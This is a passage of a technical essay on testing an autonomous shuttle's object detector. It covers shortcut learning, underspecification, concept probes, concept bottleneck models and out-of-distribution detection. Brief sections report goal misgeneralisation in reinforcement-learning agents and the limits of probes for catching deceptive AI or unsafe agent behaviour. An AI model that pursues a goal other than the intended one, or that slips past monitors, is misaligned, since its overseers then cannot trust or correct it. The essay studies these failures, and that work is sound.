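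Some evidence supports this objection. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) reports that coverage predicts classification errors better when combined with metric learning. In metric learning, a model learns which examples are similar. The result suggests that coverage of the original attributes misses some of what causes errors.

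Measuring coverage only by the model's internal features can miss gaps in the data. A detector trained to call e-scooter riders pedestrians may represent the two almost identically, so the measure could count pedestrians as similar examples and find no gap. Checking for the human-named attribute "e-scooter rider" would reveal it. Named attributes are also easier to act on, because a team can send someone to film riders in the rain, but an empty region in the model's features may not correspond to anything a camera crew could look for. It makes sense to use named attributes to decide what the data must contain, and the model's features to look for variation within each combination of attributes.

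### What synthetic data can fill

Some combinations are too rare or dangerous to film. Developers can render them in a simulator, generate them with another model or alter real photographs. Abbaspour and colleagues describe Adver-City, a data set that uses the CARLA driving simulator to recreate dangerous road layouts from accident reports, with added glare and heavy fog. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026), on the website of the self-driving company Nuro, shows a scene generated from a written description to fill a gap in coverage. In the emergency-vehicle study, the researchers used software to add most of the haze and blur to clear photographs, so they could label the exact amount in each of those photographs instead of estimating it.

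Synthetic images work best for filling a gap that developers can describe precisely. The shuttle's team knows what an e-scooter rider looks like and how darkness affects camera images, so it could render riders at many distances and angles. But software that darkens a summer photograph doesn't add a winter coat, a raised hood or the reflection of headlights on a wet path. A detector could learn to handle darkened photographs and still do badly on real December evenings.

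Synthetic data also don't help developers discover new kinds of thing, since a simulator contains only what its developers put in. A generative model may produce a surprising object, but it can't show whether or how often that object appears on the campus.

If the detector makes no errors on 3,000 rendered riders, the 3/n rule supports a claim only about riders as this simulator draws them. If all 3,000 come from the same three-dimensional model of a scooter, they may also share a feature that makes them easy to recognise. The team can check by training one detector with the rendered images and one without them, then testing both on real riders in the dark. About 150 real encounters without an error would be enough to support the 2% limit for that combination, but rendered images cannot count towards the 150.

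## Testing which concept the model has learned

Even if the shuttle's developers fill every important combination with correctly labelled images, the detector may still have learned to recognise people in the cycle lane instead of people on bicycles. Suppose that 95% of the cyclists in the images are in the cycle lane, and that the detector recognises 99% of these but only 40% of the cyclists elsewhere (the numbers are illustrative). On held-back images with the same proportions, the share of cyclists it recognises is

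0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.96

If one encounter in ten is with a cyclist, these errors add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the detector could easily stay within its 2% limit while failing to recognise 60% of the cyclists who cut across the lawn.

### Features that accompany the label

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, which they call *shortcut learning*. A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature, like the cycle lane, that accompanies the label in the training data but does not define it.

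Some shortcuts improve the score on ordinary test data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions doctors already considered cancerous. A model that ignored the marks would have done worse on held-out images from the same clinics. But a model meant to help with diagnosis has to work before anyone has drawn the marks.

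An older experiment isolates a shortcut based on colour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The program went to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials), not counting cases where the route to the gem led through the line. Its training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered. Repeating the training from different random starting points produced the same behaviour, so the preference for colour was not an accident of one training run.

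### Equal scores, different models

In other cases, the starting point makes a large difference. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-back data but may behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They also took a larger model, BiT, and repeated the last stage of its training 30 times. They tested all the copies on altered images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings.

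| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points | 52.0% | 0.5 points |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones, and a copy's standard score was a poor predictor of its score on the altered images. Although the copies scored almost the same on the standard images, pairs of them disagreed on an average of 16% of those images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet.

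D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in ten versions of a model that detects eye disease. Two versions gave almost equally reliable probabilities for images from the four types of camera used in training, but their reliability differed markedly on a fifth type. The shuttle's developers would have the same reason to repeat their tests if they changed camera suppliers.

Underspecification is in one way easier to deal with than the ink marks, because some copies with equal scores behave better than others, and the developers may be able to choose a better one without losing accuracy. They could train five copies of the detector, test each on cyclists outside the lane, and keep the best. They would then need fresh images to measure its error rate, because the best of five scores is probably partly luck. The result would apply only to that copy, so they would have to test again after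 retraining. Comparing copies would not expose a shortcut that all five had learned, as in the maze.

These experiments are now old, but newer papers describe the same problems. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses recent estimates of seed-to-seed variation in medical imaging to calculate how much more evidence researchers need before claiming that one model is better than another. *SPELUNKA* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which process both images and text, still tend to rely on accidental correlations. *MVI-Bench* (2025), which tests large vision-language models on pairs of normal and misleading images, finds that shortcuts remain hard to prevent when the training data give answers without reasons. Only a very small fraction of its cases involve accidental correlations, so it is better evidence that the problem persists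 than of how common it is.

### The wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward instead of labels. Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for an agent that still acts competently in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one the reward was meant to encourage. For example, if passengers always waited at shelters during training, a shuttle trained to collect them might learn to drive from shelter to shelter. If building work then made everyone wait across the road, the shuttle could still drive faultlessly between the shelters without collecting anyone.

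In the researchers' best-known experiment, the agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end.

Their formal definition separates this from mere incompetence. Let τ be the agent's path, p_agt(τ) the probability of that path for an agent pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) its probability for a program that isn't optimising anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

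p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The raw score can be misleading because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. According to the paper, the difference could plausibly have come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved results by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, then trained an agent with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and that agent could find coins anywhere. The failure was harder to correct in a maze with cheese in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept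 relying on location until the region was quite large. Developers therefore can't rely on a standard percentage of counterexamples.

Tests also need to measure whether the agent is pursuing the wrong goal or simply failing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this with a game in which keys open chests and only opening chests earns a reward. No test level had more than three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

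### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test of what the shuttle's detector has learned is to change one feature of a scene and keep everything else the same. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation. The team might film 100 places where the lane runs beside a lawn, with the same person in four versions of each scene, and count how often the detector outputs "cyclist".

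| | In the cycle lane | On the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Person on a bicycle | 97 | 41 |
| Same person on foot | 38 | 2 |

A detector with the intended concept would score 100 in both top-row cells and 0 in both bottom-row cells. Here, adding the bicycle raises the count by 59 in the lane and 39 on the lawn, an average of 49. Moving the person into the lane raises it by 56 with the bicycle and 36 without it, an average of 46. The lane therefore affects the answer almost as much as the bicycle.

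Editing photographs would be cheaper than filming, but the detector might react to traces of the editing. The team also has to suspect that the lane affects the detector before it can test for that effect.

Similar tests work on medical records, where doctors might expect a patient's predicted risk not to fall when a test result gets worse. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines what happens when a prostate-cancer model violates clinicians' requirements.

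If the team can't film matched scenes, it can assemble a test set in which half of the cyclists and half of the pedestrians are in the lane, so that being in the lane no longer predicts who is a cyclist. On this set, the detector from the start of this section would recognise about 70% of cyclists instead of 96%. The drop shows how much the ordinary score depends on the lane. The set can't be used directly to estimate the error rate on the campus, because its proportions are artificial.

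### Searching for groups of errors

When nobody suspects a particular feature, a program can search the errors for a pattern. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a coherent group of examples, or slice, whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin ε:

E[ℓ | S = 1] > E[ℓ] + ε

Here ℓ is the error on an example, and S is 1 for examples in the slice. The search needs separate validation images, because a deep network usually makes so few errors on its training data that those errors reveal little.

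*HiBug2* (2025) describes two approaches to finding patterns in a model's failures. Early methods usually group the failures by similarity, then have a person or a captioning program describe each group. Newer methods use large multimodal models to tag every image with attributes, then search for combinations of tags with high error rates. Grouping first can reveal a feature nobody had listed, but the group may be hard to describe. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) points out that developers who can't describe the weakness won't know what new data to collect. The shuttle's team could search by tags first, then group any errors the tags don't explain.

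A detector also makes more kinds of mistake than a classifier. *GH-ESD* (2025) analyses missed objects, false detections, badly located objects and whole-image failures. It starts with a hypothesis about the cause and tests whether errors increase as images fit the hypothesis more closely. For the shuttle, it could test whether the detector misses cyclists more often when they are further from the lane.

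Any broad search will also find weaknesses that aren't real. If a program examines 200 slices of 100 images each, and the true error rate is 2% in all of them, about three slices will show an error rate of 6% or more by chance. The team should therefore test a suspicious slice again on new images before paying for more training data.

### Probing the network

The tests described so far use only the detector's inputs and outputs. A *concept probe* examines the detector's activations, the numbers its neural network computes between input and output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, an influential version. To look for the concept "cycle lane", an analyst collects one set of images that show a cycle lane and another of random images, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate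 the two sets of activations. The direction v, at right angles to the classifier's dividing surface, represents the concept.

The next step is to measure whether the network's answer depends on that direction. If f(x) is the vector of activations for image x, and h is the "cyclist" score the network computes from them, the sensitivity is

∇h(f(x)) · v

A positive value means that moving the activations slightly in the "cycle lane" direction would raise the "cyclist" score. If most cyclist images gave positive values, the team would have good reason to film the contrast pairs.

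*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022) applied a related method to two pedestrian detectors. The method extracts named concepts from a trained network with few extra labels and without changing the network. It then checks whether the detector's outputs are consistent with logical rules about those concepts. The paper used two rules about partly hidden pedestrians. Images that score badly against the rules can be inspected more closely.

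Recent work uses similar directions in large language models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to talk about each of 50 words, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. It then added the resulting direction to the activations during a different task, and the models sometimes reported the added concept. Such an intervention is stronger evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the direction affects what the model does.

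Results depend on how the direction is found. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that ordinary linear probes did better than concept vectors on all three topics it tested, which were companies' environmental, social and governance records. With one 31-billion-parameter model, changing "Answer:" to "Final answer:" in the prompt moved the concept vectors' accuracy by 5.6 percentage points.

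Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts. They are separate networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on probing with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and covariate shift, and on finding accidental correlations and poor data. Simple alternatives did about as well on the last two tasks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that show whether a question is answerable. On familiar data, the best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and linear probes about 0.9, but the accuracy of both varied widely on other data sets. *Position* (2025) argues that these negative results come from looking for known concepts, and that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown ones. If so, they would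 suit a team that suspects a shortcut but can't guess what it is.

### The completeness score

A list of concepts that influence the detector may still leave out most of what determines its answers. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore propose a *completeness score* for the whole list. They first measure how strongly each concept is present in an input. A small network learns to reconstruct the model's activations from those concept scores alone, and the rest of the original model turns the reconstruction into an answer. If A_c is the accuracy of these answers, A_m the accuracy of the original model and A_r the accuracy of random guessing, the score is

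η = (A_c − A_r) / (A_m − A_r)

Suppose the shuttle's detector is 92% accurate on a test with equal numbers of its four classes, so guessing gets 25%. If the named concepts alone give 85%, the score is

η = (0.85 − 0.25) / (0.92 − 0.25) = 0.60 / 0.67 ≈ 0.90

Yeh and colleagues use an extreme example to show why testing concepts separately is not enough. In it, a model's answer depends on whether an odd or even number of independent yes-or-no concepts are present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the answer, so leaving out a single concept reduces the completeness score from 1 to 0.

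A high score doesn't mean that the concepts are the right ones. Suppose "bicycle", "wheels" and "riding posture" give 65% accuracy, which is a score of about 0.60. If adding "cycle lane" raises the score to 0.90, the explanation is more complete, but the new concept may be a shortcut. The team should check this with contrast pairs, because "cycle lane" might only be compensating for a poor measurement of "bicycle".

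The score also doesn't establish that the concepts suffice for driving on the campus, because it measures how well they account for the model's performance on a labelled test set. If that set labels e-scooter riders as pedestrians and the detector classifies them the same way, a list without "e-scooter" could score 1.0. The shuttle would still misjudge how fast riders move, so the list would not be conceptually complete.

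### Building the concepts into the model

In a concept bottleneck model, one part predicts named concepts and another derives the answer from them, so developers don't have to search for concepts in a finished network. A model of this kind for the shuttle might predict "bicycle", "wheels" and "riding posture", and use these to classify an object as "cyclist". In principle, a reviewer could then see the reason for each answer, and correct a wrong concept to see whether the answer changes.

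*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's predictions. In joint training, both parts learn at the same time. When the second part uses predicted probabilities, these can carry information beyond the named concepts, which is called *information leakage*. Suppose the first part gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.97 in the cycle lane and 0.93 elsewhere. A reviewer would read both as "there is a bicycle", but the second part could use the difference to detect the lane. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), leakage is weaker but still occurs when the concepts can only be 0 or 1.

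*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, training each one once. It used two measures. The first is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the concept's true value does. The second compares pairs of concepts in the same way: if one prediction reveals more about the other than the true values would, the excess counts as leakage.

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
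|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| CBM (the original design) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0 |

ECBM has near-zero leakage, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Low leakage therefore does not prove that the named concepts determine the answer.

Researchers disagree about whether leakage is a fault. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that it makes a model harder to interpret and correct. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defends leakage, and its definition also covers designs in which information can bypass the named concepts. Whether leakage is a fault probably depends on what the developers want from the model. If "e-scooter" is missing from the list, leakage might help the shuttle respond correctly to riders, but the concepts it displayed would not explain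 why, so a safety case that relied on them would be wrong even if the shuttle drove well.

### Probes as evidence of safety

Developers have a strong incentive to find trustworthy evidence inside models. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI's opacity keeps it out of many safety-critical settings, because developers can't fully set limits on its behaviour. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that linear probes detected unsafe behaviour by AI agents more reliably than the outputs of separate guard models did.

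Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think this research was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He rejects that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, but he told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and wanted them in a portfolio of methods. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes his team's move from trying to understand whole models to work it can test on current ones.

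Probes can succeed on a network that has learned nothing, which is the main objection to using them as proof. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show mathematically in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can recover many quantities from a large enough set of random features. They then tested DINOv3, a pretrained image model, on drawn scenes with people and animals. A probe recovered their positions with an R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A better-tuned probe reached 0.66 on the same network before the network had any training.

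Kutluozen and colleagues suggest further checks. One reverses the probe to measure how much of the variation in the activations the positions can explain. Positions explained 18% of it in the trained network and 2% in the untrained one, so training had made a difference, but most of the activity was unrelated to position. Another check applies the probe to scenes drawn in a different style, where the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

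A failed probe is also ambiguous, because information can be present in a form that a linear probe can't recover (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), this can happen when a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, because compressing the concepts can bend a straight boundary between them.

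Safety assessors have reason to be cautious. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepted that explanations could give a certification authority confidence, but found no concrete methods for showing that an explanation was correct. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) requires evidence that an evaluation measures the safety concern it is meant to address. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

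If a probe on the shuttle's detector separates e-scooter riders from walkers with 95% accuracy, and a probe on an untrained copy of the detector reaches 88%, training may have made the distinction easier to read. But the detector has no "e-scooter" output, so the planner never receives that distinction. Only tests of the shuttle's behaviour around riders can support a claim about how safely it treats them.

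Probes are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a probe suggests that "cyclist" depends on the lane, the team should delay release until it has tested contrast pairs. The team still needs those tests if the probe finds no such dependence, because the detector may use the lane in a way that the probe misses.

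## Recognising unfamiliar things in operation

Suppose the shuttle passes all these tests and then encounters a student riding an electric unicycle. Electric unicycles weren't on the developers' list, so the detector labels the student a pedestrian or a cyclist, perhaps with high confidence. Since developers can't list everything in advance, the shuttle needs a way to detect when none of its labels fits, and a safe way to respond.

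### Making room for "unknown"

In *open-set recognition*, a classifier may meet classes that were absent from its training data, and it has to be able to answer "unknown". Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), gave the problem a mathematical form. A conventional classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its classes, so it labels even inputs that are nothing like its training examples. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from known examples *open space*. For a classifier f that recognises one class, the *open-space risk* is

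R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. S is a large ball that contains both all the training examples of the class and O, the open space that the classifier also assigns to the class. The risk is therefore the share of the labelled region that lies far from any training example.

If the shuttle's detector used only two measurements, all its pedestrian examples might fall in a circle of radius 1 (the numbers are again illustrative). A classifier that labels half of a surrounding circle of radius 10 "pedestrian" covers an area of 50π, of which 49π is open space, so its risk is 0.98. One that accepts only points within a radius of 2 has a risk of 0.75. Shrinking the radius to 1 reduces the risk to 0, but the classifier then rejects any pedestrian who differs slightly from the examples. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise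 R_O + λR_E, where R_O is the open-space risk, R_E is the error on the training data and λ is a weight.

### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

Most OOD detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and the other 5% cause false alarms. The main families of detector differ in how they calculate the score.

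The simplest methods use the classifier's confidence and raise an alarm if its highest probability is low. But those probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores z for the listed classes. Scores of 9, 6, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 95%, and so do scores of 4, 1, −3 and −4, although the second set shows much weaker evidence for every class. The *energy score* instead uses the sum in the denominator of the probability formula, and this sum is 148 times smaller for the second set.

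Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, using the network's activations. The Mahalanobis method works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the activations φ(x) at a late layer.
2. Average the activations for each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
3. Combine the deviations from those means into one covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each activation normally varies and which ones vary together.
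4. For a new image, calculate its distance to every class: d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).
5. Keep the smallest distance and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

Suppose two unrelated activations have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the pedestrian mean is (2, 5). An object at (6, 5) is at a distance of 4²/4 = 4, and an object at (2, 7) is at a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. The second object is closer to the mean in a straight line, but its calculated distance is larger because pedestrians hardly vary in that direction. If the threshold is 6 and no other class is nearer, only the second object causes an alarm.

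*Reconstruction* methods train a network called an autoencoder to compress and rebuild familiar images. The network should rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large error flags an image as unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues report that this method is less accurate for inputs at the edge of the familiar range, and that adding a Mahalanobis distance helps.

In *outlier training*, developers collect or generate examples of unfamiliar things and train the detector to separate them from familiar ones. According to Hodge and colleagues, such detectors may do well on the kinds of outlier they trained on but poorly on others. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, found a similar weakness in a Mahalanobis method that uses outliers only to decide how much weight each layer gets. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic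 curve was 98% on medical images but 54% on ImageNet photographs (guessing would give 50%). The shuttle's team would need outliers that resemble whatever turns up on the campus, but it doesn't know what that will be.

### What an alarm can reveal

Hodge and colleagues draw the world as a set of regions. The operational design domain (ODD) is part of everything a system could meet, and the model covers only some of the ODD. The area the model covers also has gaps, where the model has learned something wrongly or not at all.

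| Where the input falls | Example from the shuttle | Is an alarm likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | A snow shower halfway round the campus | Yes, if it changes the images enough |
| Inside the ODD, but not covered by the model | A student on an electric unicycle | Less so, because the student looks like a pedestrian |
| In a gap inside the model's area | A cyclist on the lawn | Often not, because the training data contain similar images |

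E-scooter riders are harder to flag, because the training images include them, labelled "pedestrian". A detector fitted to those images should raise no alarm, even though the concept set has no category for riders. It also wouldn't respond if the university changed the rule about how to treat riders, since the images would stay the same. An alarm shows only that an input is unlike the training data, so the detector can't replace the earlier search for missing concepts.

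Hodge and colleagues find uses for OOD detection at every stage of development. When developers write the specification, they should set a measurable target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, and decide what happens after an alarm. When they prepare the data, they can use OOD detection to find irrelevant or wrongly labelled images. During training and verification, they can use it to find the model's weaknesses, and consider the results when deciding whether to release the model. In operation, a monitor should look for gradual changes across many inputs as well as single strange inputs.

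### Near and distant novelties

Benchmarks test a detector on classes that its classifier never learned. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) calls these classes "near" if they are similar in meaning to the known classes and "far" if their content or setting is very different. Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 methods on a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One was their own, PRISM, which combines activations from early and late layers before measuring distance. The table shows how many novel images passed as familiar when the threshold let through 95% of the familiar ones.

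| Novel images | Group | Missed by PRISM | Missed by the best method for that set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (classes similar to ImageNet's) | Near | 83% | 69% |
| NINCO (hand-picked difficult images) | Near | 70% | 59% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | Far | 43% | 43% |
| iNaturalist (biological categories) | Far | 36% | 26% |
| Textures | Far | 9% | 9% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Extreme | 0% | 0% |

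Even the best method missed more than half of the near images. Choosing a method is also difficult, because none was best on every set. The energy score flagged none of the handwritten digits, although they look nothing like ImageNet photographs.

The gap between near and far comes partly from how researchers built the benchmark. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that the ImageNet groups reflect how hard the images are to detect, not strictly how similar they are in meaning. Some of the misses are also debatable. Krumpl and colleagues describe an SSB-Hard image labelled "black olives" that shows a pizza, and pizza is an ImageNet class. But a gap also appears with CIFAR-10, a set of small images for which similarity helps define the groups. PRISM missed 54% of the images from the related CIFAR-100 set and 13% of the handwritten digits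 in that test.

These tests use whole images, whereas the shuttle's detector first has to find each object in a scene. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) tested this harder task with YOLOv8, an object detector trained on the Pascal VOC image set. Three common scoring methods recognised only 3% to 17% of near unknown objects as unknown, and 3% to 10% of far ones. Far objects were harder here, perhaps because the network never picked many of them out from the background, which left nothing to score. A cargo drone on the path might cause no alarm for the same reason.

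### Familiar things in unfamiliar conditions

A pedestrian in thick fog can also look unlike the training data. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that detectors of the time could not flag a large share of novel classes without also flagging a large share of familiar things whose appearance had changed. In one example, three detectors rated a familiar image as more familiar than 99% of novel images. After a modest change in the image's appearance, that figure fell to 84% for one detector and about 61% for the other two, although the correct label and the classifier's answer stayed the same.

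According to *COOkeD* (2025), near test sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far test sets also differ considerably in appearance. A detector can therefore do well on the far sets in ordinary benchmarks by reacting to lighting or style instead of recognising that the classes are new. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes the test fairer by giving the known and novel classes the same changes in appearance.

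Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with the pedestrian in fog. *COOkeD* counts her as familiar, on the grounds that a classifier should be able to handle changes in appearance. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, would judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions, since a classifier can get unusual inputs right and still make dangerous mistakes on ordinary ones. Their test suits the shuttle better, because an alarm is useful only if the shuttle is about to misclassify the pedestrian.

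The right response to an alarm also depends on its cause. In fog, a second sensor or a cleaned-up image may be enough to recover the right label. Ferreira and colleagues warn that the response to a novel class should not depend on getting a better prediction. Slowing down and moving closer can help a shuttle recognise a distant bicycle, but the shuttle will still have no category for an electric unicycle two metres away.

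### Why most alarms are false

Imagine a much better detector than those in the benchmarks, which catches 95% of novel things and raises a false alarm for only 5% of familiar ones. If one encounter in 1,000 is novel, which is close to the rate of unseen kinds estimated earlier, 100,000 encounters would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 95 | 5 | 100 |
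| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. At 500 encounters a day, a shuttle that stops at each alarm will stop about 25 times a day, but only about once every two days for something novel. If it waits a minute each time for a remote worker to check the camera, it will lose about 25 minutes of its 12-hour day. The worker will reject about 53 false alarms for each real one and may start rejecting alarms out of habit. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a cyclist is riding close behind.

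A more realistic detector that misses 59% of novel things, as the best method did on NINCO, would still raise 5,036 alarms, but only 41 would be real. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more novel things. For half of the alarms to be real, a detector that caught 95% of novel things could raise a false alarm for only about one in 1,050 familiar things.

The 5% false-alarm rate also has to apply to whole encounters. If a camera records a pedestrian in 30 frames and each frame has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. Successive frames are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a shuttle that reacted to single frames would probably still stop for a large share of the people it passed. The team could require an alarm to last for several frames, though that would delay the response to something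 truly new.

A milder response makes the same detector much more useful. If the shuttle slows down for ten seconds at each alarm instead of stopping, it spends about four minutes a day at reduced speed. It can also record each encounter that sets off an alarm. The developers would then find 95 of the 100 novel encounters by reviewing only about 5% of all encounters.

### Avoiding obstacles without naming them

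The shuttle could instead avoid any solid object without identifying it. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. If the shuttle also measures how objects move, it can predict the unicyclist's path without a label.

This approach, known as *class-agnostic* obstacle detection, doesn't depend on an alarm, so it still works when the OOD detector misses something. But stopping for every object would be too cautious. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, emergency braking should stop a car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal can't tell the two apart. Measured speed also gives little warning that a unicyclist waiting at the kerb is about to set off. Some hazards, such as flood water or an open manhole, aren't solid obstacles.

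Another option is to add an "unknown" class and train it on things outside the other categories. As with outlier training, the examples may not resemble what the shuttle encounters later. Scheirer and colleagues quote Zhou and Huang's remark that "each negative example is negative in its own way". The planner also needs a safer rule for this class than Uber's, which assumed that unknown objects would stay still. It could instead assume that an unknown object might move at the highest plausible speed for its size.

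### Do open-vocabulary models make concept sets obsolete?

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. An *open-vocabulary* detector uses this training to look for whatever a person types, so the shuttle's team could add "electric unicycle" without collecting images or retraining. A larger model could describe an object nobody had asked about and suggest what it might do next. Such models have learned from far more kinds of thing than a campus team could list. On this view, the shuttle can use the whole of language instead of a fixed concept set, and the team can skip most of the work of listing and covering categories.

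Hodge and colleagues cite a study in which CLIP, an early vision-language model, detected novel classes similar to the known ones with over 90% accuracy when researchers gave it only the names of the novel classes. They also describe systems that use foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to choose a safe fallback when a robot meets something unfamiliar.

The CLIP result depended on knowing the new objects' names in advance, which the shuttle's team can't do for a truly unexpected object. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need those names, because it compares images with a selection of "negative" texts as well as the known classes. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the method missed 61% of the NINCO images and 18% of the textures. Its NINCO result was no better than that of the best method in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison,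 which used no text, though the two tests used different networks. The largest multimodal models of 2026 are far more capable than CLIP and may do better.

Changes in conditions also cause problems. Hodge and colleagues report that models derived from CLIP perform worse when the appearance of images changes, and that even slight noise can make some foundation models' accuracy collapse. A model that recognises an electric unicycle in a clear photograph may not recognise one at 30 metres on a wet December evening.

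Open-vocabulary models make it much easier to add a concept, but the developers still have to decide which concepts matter and test the shuttle's behaviour around them. A model's vocabulary contains "electric unicycle", "spaniel" and "terrier", but doesn't determine which of these words should change what the shuttle does. The planner also needs an estimate of how fast a unicyclist can accelerate, and the safety case needs evidence of how often the model recognises one. The rule that the shuttle must treat e-scooter riders as cyclists is the university's own, so a model could label every scooter correctly without applying it.

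For now, the shuttle could use class-agnostic detection to avoid collisions with solid objects and slow down whenever the OOD detector raises an alarm. A vision-language model could then suggest names for the objects in the 25 recordings saved each day. A wrong name in these recordings would waste a few minutes of a developer's time, whereas the same mistake in the planner could cause a collision.

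## Detecting that the meaning of a label has changed

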